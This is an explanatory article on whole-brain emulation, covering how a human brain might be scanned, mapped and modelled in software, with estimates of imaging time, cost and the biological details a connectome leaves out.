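# Whole-brain emulation: copying human minds into software, running them faster, and what it would mean for existing people

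## What is whole-brain emulation?

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on a computer so that it works through the same internal processes as the brain. The brain could be a worm's or a mouse's, and most laboratory work so far concerns small animals, but most of the interest and debate is about humans. If the method worked on a person, the result would be a software mind that proponents hope would have that person's memories, skills and character. In fiction and much of the older literature, the process is called "uploading" and its product an "upload". Plainer terms are "emulation" for the software mind and "original" for the biological person it came from.

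Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of the most recent survey, estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

The brain signals mainly through neurons, cells that receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites and send them out along another fibre, the axon. The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a thousandth of a second. Inputs raise or lower the neuron's voltage, and the neuron fires when its voltage rises past a threshold. Neurons fire slowly compared with electronic circuits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) compiles recordings from patients that often show averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest, rising to 10 or 20 and sometimes more in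 some neurons during a task.

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and activity can change that strength for anywhere from a fraction of a second to years. New synapses also grow and old ones disappear. These changes are called plasticity, and learning depends on them. Learning a piano piece, for example, physically changes the brain, which is why people hope to find memories in a scan.

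A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, and through which synapses. Researchers have long disagreed about how much such a map explains. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon replied that one could know every connection and still not know how the brain turns electrical signals into thought.

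The usual estimates for the human brain are about 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses, but both are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the first figure to a study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has satisfactorily explained the gap. For synapses, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most reliable count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. These uncertainties wouldn't affect the emulation of a particular person, since the scan would record however many neurons that person has, but they make every estimate of the resources required less certain.

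### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford report whose framework the field still uses, divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Simulation includes a body and surroundings, but the process is easier to follow with the body as a separate step.

The scan records one brain's neurons, their connections, and as much as possible about the strength of each synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares this to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers set by training that distinguish it from other networks with the same design. With the methods now in prospect, the scan would be destructive. Technicians would preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it up, and the biological person would not survive.

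The next step is to build the model. Software traces each fibre through the images, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types, and estimates the numbers that govern each cell's behaviour, such as how readily it fires and how fast it recovers. A scan of dead tissue shows no activity, so the rules for turning structure into behaviour have to come from other data. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers tune these numbers against recordings of living neurons. A human emulation would therefore combine general rules learned from many brains, most of them not human, with the particular wiring of one person's brain.

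Running the model is conceptually the simplest part. The computer takes the state of every neuron at one instant, uses each neuron's inputs to calculate its state a moment later, and repeats. The program has no separate instructions for producing thoughts or memories, so if they occur, they occur for the same reasons as in the brain. The computer may take more or less than a second to simulate a second of brain activity, so the emulated mind could run slower or faster than the original.

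Finally, the model needs a body, virtual or robotic, and surroundings to see and touch. In an early essay, *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. He thought that even crude fingers and eyes or ears might make life worth living, and would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing whether a simulated body is good enough by connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled.

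These steps do not require anyone to understand how the brain as a whole produces a mind. Hanson compares them to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that this is possible in principle. The modeller needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and could have both without any insight into why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. They add that in practice some understanding has to come first, because without it nobody knows which features of the tissue to record.

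### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator is a program that lets a modern machine run software written for an old one. It reproduces the old machine's processor and memory, and what they do with stored information, but leaves out the currents in the old circuits because they make no difference to the software. A simulation only has to match the system's output, by any method.

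Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes according to a rule f, given inputs I, and let it produce outputs through a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the system if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as the system's rule f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the original. The second condition excludes models that work quite differently inside but use a clever G to produce the right outputs.

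No emulation could reproduce a brain's behavior exactly. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting states grow until the networks behave completely differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. By this standard, an emulation need not do exactly what the original person would have done, as long as it stays within the range of what that person might have done in the same circumstances.

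A language model trained on a person's diary shows the difference. It may pick up her phrasing and opinions, and it can answer questions about events she wrote down. If asked about an afternoon she never mentioned, it may still produce an answer, perhaps one her friends would believe, but the answer will come from the diary's style and from what people generally do with their afternoons. If she remembers that afternoon, it changed her synapses, so an emulation made from a good enough scan would inherit the memory, along with everything else she had never told anyone.

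Some people have proposed recording all of a person's experiences and actions and rebuilding the brain from those, but Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the recording would hold too little information. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, scattered among some 10²² possible connections, while a lifetime's recording comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is at most two bits for each synapse, with nothing left to specify which neurons it joins. The recording might still be enough for a good imitation of the person, since much of the wiring may make no difference that a friend would notice.

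Even specialists still use these terms inconsistently. In a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, Schons calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is as unlike a brain's as a jet's is unlike a bird's. By the definitions above, they simulate some human behaviour, but nobody thinks they are emulations.

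"The same internal workings" always means the same at some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains show scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger and slower events do not depend on the fine detail of the smaller and faster ones. Computers have this property, since their logic does not depend on the exact current in each wire, but turbulent fluids lack it. If that assumption is wrong for brains, a model that left out the smallest parts would never become an emulation, however much data went into it.

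How much must a model contain to deserve the name? Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of individual synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each neuron as a single electrical unit (a compartment neuron divides it into several linked parts);
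- operate at the timescale of spikes.

The list omits plasticity, the change in the strength of connections between neurons, and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. An emulation whose connection strengths never change could therefore meet every condition and be unable to learn anything. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives Schons's own, stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It adds plasticity, neuromodulation, compartment neurons and a virtual body.

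The meaning of "whole brain" has shifted too. The survey's full text of 2025 sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. The current threshold, given on the website and in the revised summary published with *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* in January 2026, is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume requirement matters more than the extra five percentage points. The human cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume, while the cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion. Under the 90% threshold, a model could lack more than half of the cortex's neurons and still count as whole.

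A model can meet the minimal criteria and still be inaccurate. The criteria describe what goes into the model, and one with every required component could still have the wrong synaptic strengths and behave unlike any living brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* points out that quite different parameter settings can produce similar activity, so matching a few recordings does not prove accuracy either. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) therefore treat fidelity as something to establish through separate tests of the network and the emulated person.

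The standard for emulating a person is much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success, starting with a parts list and a complete scan. At higher levels, a model produces recognisable brain activity such as sleep, and then the full range of human behaviour and learning, but without being any particular person. An "individual brain emulation" resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. At the top they place three further achievements, which they left mostly unexamined: filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being a continuation of the person whose brain was scanned.

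### Where the idea came from

Speculation of this kind goes back at least to 1929, when the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones while their consciousness continued. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its first popular technical form in *Mind Children* (1988), where software takes over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. A year later the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis. He predicted that a full map of the connections in something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". No such map of a human brain exists yet, and emulation would require more than the map. The Allen Institute's 2026 article puts human emulation a few decades away.

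In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", Hanson turned from engineering to economics and asked what would follow if people could copy workers as they copy software. He expected the number of workers to grow rapidly and wages to fall. His argument assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI, but AI has since advanced much further than emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007. Participants discussed what machines and measurements the project would need, and deliberately left ethics, identity and economic effects for later. The 2025 survey is the first comprehensive reassessment since the roadmap.

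People want the technology for different reasons. Neuroscientists want to run experiments on an emulated brain that are impossible on living tissue, and the Allen Institute's article also mentions hopes of using it to test drugs and study Alzheimer's disease and addiction. Others want to use it to survive, and Hanson described stored backups that would give near immortality to those who could afford them. He also expected emulations to run at many times human speed, fitting years of thought into weeks. Schons entered the field hoping that brain-based models would make advanced AI safer, but has become less sure of this as AI development has sped up.

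These hopes depend on different things. The scientific and medical ones require only that emulation works, and an accurate emulation of a mouse brain would be enough for some of them. The hope of survival also depends on a harder question, whether the emulation would be the same person, because a perfect copy is no comfort to a dying person if it is somebody else. Even if emulation works and the original person lives on in it, the benefits could go to the people rich or able enough to go first, to everyone, or mainly to the copies.

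## How would a human brain be scanned?

To scan a human brain, technicians would first pump a fixative, a chemical that locks proteins in place and stops decay, through the blood vessels. They would then remove the brain, stain or swell the tissue to make its structure visible, cut it into pieces that fit the microscopes, and image the pieces. Software would line up the images and trace each fibre from one to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. Laboratories already do all of this with small animals and tiny samples of human tissue. A whole human brain needs the same steps for about 1.2 litres of tissue, and most of the difficulty comes from that volume.

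The images must be sharp enough to follow the thinnest fibres, which are axons only about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. A synapse is larger, at 200 to 800 nanometres across. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the usual requirement as 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel. At 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images. If the software loses track of the axon in one image, it may attach everything beyond that point to the wrong cell, or to none.

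### Electrons, light and X-rays

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the connectomes that exist. They use a beam of electrons in place of light, which can resolve details far smaller than a synapse, and heavy-metal stains make the cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories cut the tissue beforehand into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others image the surface of a block, remove a thin layer and image the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which makes the result equally sharp in every direction. But the beam destroys the tissue it removes, so a person's brain could not be imaged again, whereas slices stored on a silicon wafer can be.

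Electron microscopes don't show chemistry well. Two synapses can look the same but contain different receptors, the proteins that detect the chemical signal, and a model may need data on which ones are present.

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope, which normally blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, can show finer detail. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, routinely to between 4 and 16 times its original width. After sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 16 nanometres apart are about 250 apart, so the microscope can separate them. Fluorescent antibodies that stick to chosen proteins then show where those proteins are. LICONN, a 2025 version of the method, produced images of mouse brain tissue that software and proofreaders could trace about as accurately as electron-microscope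 images. The images also showed which synapses excite and which inhibit. So far the method has worked on small samples, but nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain, and uneven swelling between batches could make the pieces hard to fit together.

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so the brain would need far fewer cuts. But this kind of imaging requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. X-rays have resolved individual synapses under special laboratory conditions, but the fast scans are much coarser. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons, has scanned one cubic millimetre a minute and aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. At that speed, one X-ray beam would finish in a little over two years. The images would show cells and long-distance fibres, but not synapses.

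A faster way to image the synapses might be to expand the tissue and then X-ray it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a proposal to emulate humans before 2040, mentions an estimate by the researcher Logan Collins that scanning a human brain this way would take about one year. One participant explains that an X-ray scan could label only a few kinds of molecule, because few atoms give distinct signals under X-rays, whereas chemists have many dyes that glow in different colours of visible light. That participant thinks a working emulation will probably need dozens of kinds of molecule to be labelled.

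The table compares the three methods, using figures from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A machine-year is the work one machine does running day and night for a year.

| Method | Detail in brain tissue | Tissue imaged per machine-year | Molecules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 10 nm or finer | About 6 mm³ | Very few |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | About 1.3 mm³ | Around 20 proteins in the best related protocols |
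| X-ray imaging | Under 40 nm at best, 300 nm at high speed | About 500,000 mm³ at 300 nm, far less at synapse level | Very few |

### How long would the imaging take?

An electron microscope scanning in voxels 10 nanometres wide would record 100,000 voxels along each millimetre, or 10¹⁵ in a cubic millimetre. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would therefore require 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. A photograph of the Earth's entire surface would need about that many pixels to show details smaller than a millimetre.

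The fastest machines split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but changing samples and other stoppages bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million. Taking the higher figure:

1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

At the higher speed, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain, and finishing in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. At the lower speed, one would need about 380,000 years, and finishing in ten would take about 38,000. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* quotes an independent estimate of 30,000 microscopes for a decade, which falls between the two. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so buying 19,000 would cost between $9.5 billion and $190 billion, and maintaining them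 for three to five years would cost a similar amount.

The result depends heavily on voxel size. Doubling the voxels' width to 20 nanometres cuts their number by a factor of eight and the total to about 24,000 machine-years. But 20 nanometres is near the coarsest resolution at which researchers believe tracing is possible, and finding out after the scan that they were wrong would be expensive.

Scanning a mouse brain with twenty machines would take about four years by the same calculation. This is also a projection, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

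Expansion microscopy is slower at present. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with a standard microscope, and at that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. A forum author's rough calculation, made with the help of an AI model, assumes a microscope that reads voxels 56 times as fast and arrives at about 16,000 machine-years. Existing microscopes reach that speed, but at a resolution too low for tracing every fibre, and nobody has yet combined them with LICONN's tissue preparation. The estimate also allows for only one round of staining, and each further round to label more proteins would add to the time. These microscopes cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, so if the combination worked, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost a few billion dollars, which governments already spend on single scientific projects.

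### Tracing the fibres and correcting the errors

Software turns the microscope images into a wiring diagram. It first aligns neighbouring images, then assigns each voxel to a neuron and marks the synapses. Its errors either split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons into one. Merges can be worse for an emulation because they add connections that the person never had.

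Finding and fixing these mistakes is called proofreading, and it has been the most expensive part of the process. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. One estimate is that proofreading a mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion.

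Software is quickly reducing the proofreading work. PATHFINDER, an AI system from 2025, proposes many ways of assembling the pieces of a neuron and uses a second model to judge which result looks like a real one. On high-quality images, it let people proofread 84 times as much in the same time. If the same gain held for human tissue, the 150 million years of work would fall to about 1.8 million. That is still far too much, but two or three more improvements of that size would cut it to a few hundred years or less, which an ordinary laboratory team could do.

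Another approach is to give every neuron its own label. Harmless viruses carry genes for marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces its own random combination of them along its whole length. Software could then recognise two pieces of the same neuron even if the slice between them were missing. A research organisation called E11 Bio is developing this for whole mammalian brains. The main obstacle is getting the genes into every cell, since even one of the better viruses that can be injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of them. A human would also have to receive the gene therapy before dying, because only living neurons can make the proteins.

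The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that images of one human brain, at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and all the digital storage in the world came to about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Current methods can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 exabytes, or the contents of several large data centres. Most of the images could be deleted once the tracing was finished and checked, although researchers would probably want to keep them until they were sure which details mattered.

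### What has been mapped so far

The first connectome was of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues traced it by hand, combining images of several worms, and published it in 1986. About ten more worm connectomes now exist.

The next complete map of an adult brain came almost forty years later, in 2024. It covered the roughly 140,000 neurons of a female fruit fly and required 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In September 2026 a large international consortium published the entire central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome to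 date, and the first in which the brain and nerve cord are still joined through the neck. That matters for emulation because researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

Mapping even a small brain takes a lot of work. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue from a male fly. Proofreading the 166,691 neurons took about 44 person-years. The ion-beam microscopes were precise but slow, each averaging less than a million voxels a second. At that pace and resolution, imaging a human brain would take more than 100 million machine-years, so the earlier figure of 190,000 machine-years is based on machines hundreds of times faster.

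The "complete" map is missing many synapses. The team is confident that it found essentially every neuron that could be traced, but the detection software missed about a fifth of the synapses, and about a fifth of those it reported were not real. Only 40% of the detected connections have both ends on an identified neuron, mostly because the receiving end often lies on a tiny twig that nobody has attached to a cell. The map is still good enough for studying circuits, because strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses and some of those will appear in it. The gaps would be a bigger problem for emulating a particular person if some of that person's memories depended on the missing synapses.

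The largest completed scans of mammalian brain tissue cover pieces about the size of a grain of sand. One is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People had fully proofread about 1,700 of those neurons by 2025. Researchers are now aiming for ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, a little under a millionth of a human brain, and came from the cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. A team led from Harvard cut it into more than 5,000 slices and collected 1,400 terabytes of images (Costandi, 2026, *Afterlife*). It contained about 57,000 cells, 16,000 of them neurons, and the first release included only 104 that experts had proofread.

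The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold over about four decades, faster than these sizes suggest. In 2025 dollars, the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. (Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish brains, but proofreading isn't finished.) At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require a cost of about 12 cents per neuron, a further drop of more than 800-fold. That is plausible only if software does nearly all of the proofreading, because cheap labour couldn't reduce the cost that far.

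### Why not scan a living brain?

A scan that left the person alive would avoid the question of whether scanning amounts to death. Hospital scanners can already image living brains, but they can't be improved enough to show synapses, because each kind of radiation that can get into the brain reaches a physical limit at a much coarser resolution.

Tissue scatters light, so in mice, microscopes can pick out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Most of a human brain lies several centimetres down, behind a skull. Even in perfectly clear tissue, light would blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Swelling the tissue to sixteen times its width gets around this limit, but nobody can do that to a living brain.

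Magnetic resonance imaging can scan the whole brain, but its signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, and smaller voxels contain fewer of them. A voxel 10 nanometres wide holds a trillionth as many as one a tenth of a millimetre wide, which is finer than most hospital scans use. The signal from the smaller voxel would be too weak to distinguish from noise. X-rays penetrate well enough, but the doses needed to see synapses damage even dead tissue that researchers have treated with chemicals to help it withstand them.

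A scanner inside a living person's head would also have to send out a large amount of data, even if it skipped the images and sent only the wiring diagram. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of which two neurons each synapse joins would take up about 1.5 petabytes for the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone. Living synapses can change within minutes, so a slow scan would mix together different states of the brain. Even spreading the transfer over a day would require about 140 gigabits a second, continuously. Neuralink's implant, one of the most advanced in human trials, has 1,024 electrodes, and each picks up signals from only a few nearby cells.

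People have proposed several ways around these limits. Some dyes make living tissue more transparent, and new algorithms can partly correct for scattering. Both may let researchers see deeper into a mouse, but neither removes the 250-nanometre blur. "Neural dust" would scatter tiny sensors throughout the brain and read them by ultrasound. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says no foreseeable technology could record every neuron in a mouse at once, with neural dust as a speculative exception. Even if neural dust worked, it would record activity rather than wiring, and many different wirings can produce the same activity. Stimulating neurons one at a time and watching the effects would narrow down the possible wirings, but a human brain has 86 billion neurons.

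The most ambitious idea is a swarm of microscopic robots that map the brain from inside. Because they would be next to the synapses, they would solve the depth problem and perhaps the resolution problem. They would still have to get their data out without heating or damaging the tissue, and nobody has a working design. Every plan based on existing instruments destroys the brain, although scanning a living brain hasn't been proven impossible.

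### Preserving a brain until someone can scan it

No one can scan a human brain yet, so some people hope to have theirs stored until someone can. The older practice is cryonics. A company replaces the blood with chemicals that prevent ice and cools the body to −196°C, in the hope that future doctors will revive it. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people. Costandi reports that researchers in the field now mostly favour emulation over revival.

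A brain preserved for scanning doesn't need repairable cells, as long as their connections remain visible under a microscope. Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy developed a method that relies on this, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians first pump in aldehydes, the kind of fixative that connectome laboratories use, and then a strong antifreeze so that the brain can be kept cold without ice crystals tearing it apart. The aldehydes bind the proteins together in a way nobody knows how to reverse, so a person who chooses this method is relying on scanning becoming possible.

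Good evidence shows that the method works under ideal conditions. Every connectome described above began with chemical fixation, and the fibres and synapses could still be traced. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a whole pig brain preserved with Song and Fahy's method, after electron-microscope images showed its fine structure intact. But the pig was under anaesthetic when preservation began, so its brain had fresh blood until the fixative arrived, and the human cortex sample came straight from an operating theatre.

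Most deaths make preservation harder. The brain may be short of oxygen for hours beforehand, and after the heart stops, clots and swelling can close small blood vessels and keep the fixative from reaching whole regions. The start-up Nectome therefore plans to begin within minutes of death. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to join its waiting list in 2018. Al Bayan's *A Successful Experiment in Preserving the Brain from Damage After Death* (June 2026) reported that an American company had announced that it had preserved a brain's fine structure after death, and that scientists were arguing about it.

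In a recent survey led by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, more than 300 American physicians estimated the chance that preserving a brain under the right conditions could keep enough information for future revival. Their median estimate was 25.5%. Few physicians have traced a neuron through a stack of images, so the survey is better evidence of their attitudes than of how well brain tissue can be preserved. A better test would be to sample many parts of a human brain preserved after an ordinary death and see how many of the fibres people can still trace.

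## What must be known besides the wiring?

To run a model of a brain, a computer needs the brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, as well as data on how strongly each synapse acts, how long its effect lasts, and how much input each neuron needs before it fires. Most of those numbers don't appear in a connectome, and some of them change while the brain is working.

Wiring narrows down what a network can do. In *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2014) studied networks in which signals flow in only one direction, and asked which computations the wiring rules out regardless of how individual neurons respond. Some designs may rule out certain computations, but for others one would have to know more about the neurons to draw any conclusion. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and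 still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral researcher Davy Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information.

### How a model neuron works

One of the simplest models that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, so it has a single voltage, which rises with input and leaks back towards a resting level:

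τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the current arriving from the synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how much voltage a given current produces. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage settles. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to V₀.

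Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −55, so its input has to raise the voltage by 15 millivolts. The synapses supply a steady 0.16 nanoamperes, which across a resistance of 100 megohms raises the voltage by up to 16 millivolts, just enough. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the voltage takes about 55 milliseconds to reach the threshold, and the neuron fires about 18 times a second. If the resistance is 10% lower, at 90 megohms, the same current raises the voltage by only 14.4 millivolts, to −55.6, and the neuron never fires.

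Two neurons with the same wiring can behave differently if their membranes differ in electrical resistance. Resistance depends largely on how many ion channels are open. These channels are proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, and ordinary electron-microscope images don't show them. Because real input fluctuates, a 10% error in resistance would more often change how frequently a neuron fires than silence it completely, but a brain model needs such numbers for billions of neurons.

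In a compartment neuron, each segment of the cell has its own voltage, and the model calculates the current flowing between neighbours. This lets the model capture how an input's effect can depend on its location. Two signals that arrive together on one branch of a dendrite may set off a local spike there, while the same signals on separate branches may fade before they reach the cell body. A point neuron would add them up the same way in both cases. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, although some models use thousands. Each compartment can have its own mix of ion channels, which adds to the values that researchers have to determine.

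Simulating every atom would remove the need to choose which details to include, but it is far too slow. Even powerful computers can usually simulate the atoms in and around an ion channel for only a few microseconds, and many of the channel's important movements take milliseconds or longer. Any practical emulation therefore has to use a simplified description of its molecules.

### What a scan leaves out, from milliseconds to months

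The fastest missing process is the neuron's electrical response, which takes milliseconds. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher davidad explains why a modeller might be able to ignore most of the cell's chemistry. People react within a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else in fast thinking must be electrical and happen at membranes, because that is where voltage differences exist. The modeller would still have to know how many of each kind of protein the membranes contain, and davidad is about 70% confident that this will be an obstacle.

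His argument covers only fast thinking. As a commenter in the discussion objected, most of what people value in a mind takes longer than five minutes, which is long enough for slower processes to matter.

Over periods of up to a few seconds, a synapse's strength depends on how much the neuron has just used it. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up part of the synapse's store of resources, which then refills. If each spike uses half of what is left, the second of two spikes in quick succession has half the effect of the first, and a third has a quarter. Other synapses get stronger with rapid use. A modeller therefore needs to know how much of its resources each synapse uses per spike and how fast they recover, as well as the synapse's strength.

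Learning depends on changes that last for hours or longer. According to a common rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. In its simple form, the rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts, and some learning depends on much longer gaps. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, gives the example of an animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food and later avoids it. The new taste starts two chemical changes inside neurons of the cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight, which presumably allow the later sickness to affect the right cells. Testing the neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss these changes.

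Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and branches and lose old ones. Researchers can't yet track these changes reliably, and a destructive scan captures only one moment. It would record the results of a lifetime of learning, but not the rules by which the brain learns.

Some signals between neurons don't travel through the wiring. During suckling, a group of neurons in a mother's brain releases the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link the cells. Researchers took about twenty years to work out that the cells coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and that these chemicals spread to neighbouring cells. A connectome would not show this process, which is an example of neuromodulation. Scientists know of hundreds of such chemical signals but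 have sensors that work in living brains for only about 12 to 15 of them.

Glia, the brain's other main group of cells, add further slow processes. In the region that keeps the body's daily rhythm, some glia switch genes on and off over each day and influence when an animal is active. Neurons can also make lasting changes to which genes they use. Byrnes thinks most human learning happens in and around synapses, but doubts that a model without gene activity would behave correctly.

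### What could a frozen emulation do?

A frozen emulation, whose connection strengths never change, could still do a lot. People can picture an upside-down purple tree and answer questions about it without any lasting change to their synapses, because the brain combines what it already knows and holds the question in mind through continuing activity. But once that activity faded, the emulation would not remember the conversation.

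Davidad thinks that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such emulations have been compared to H.M., an American patient who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. But H.M. could still improve at physical skills with practice, and an emulation that was unable to learn couldn't.

A frozen emulation might still be useful for tasks that rely on what the person had already learned. Commenters on the discussion imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before an exam. One guessed that the emulation would do about as well as the student, and another agreed that it might, because most of the learning had happened in the months of practice. The second commenter also imagined a frozen physicist, who would know a lot of string theory but couldn't write groundbreaking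 papers, since that requires weeks of building new knowledge on other new knowledge.

Adding learning rules creates another risk, because the effects of small mistakes in them can accumulate. Each change to a synapse alters the brain's activity, which then causes further changes. Suppose an emulation learns slightly more from unpleasant surprises than the original person did. Her friends might notice nothing on the first day, but after a year she might be much more anxious, because each time she avoided something, she missed a chance to learn that it was harmless.

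Drugs give some idea of how sensitive learning and mood are, since they can affect both without first rewiring the brain. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and antidepressants that act on serotonin can change people's emotional responses. But nobody knows how accurate an emulation's learning rules would have to be to keep someone's personality intact for a year, and we couldn't find out by testing a frozen emulation.

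### How could researchers fill the gaps?

The most direct way to learn what the wiring doesn't show is to record living neurons and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, half the neurons in *C. elegans* and 1% of those in a mouse. Most are too slow to catch every spike.

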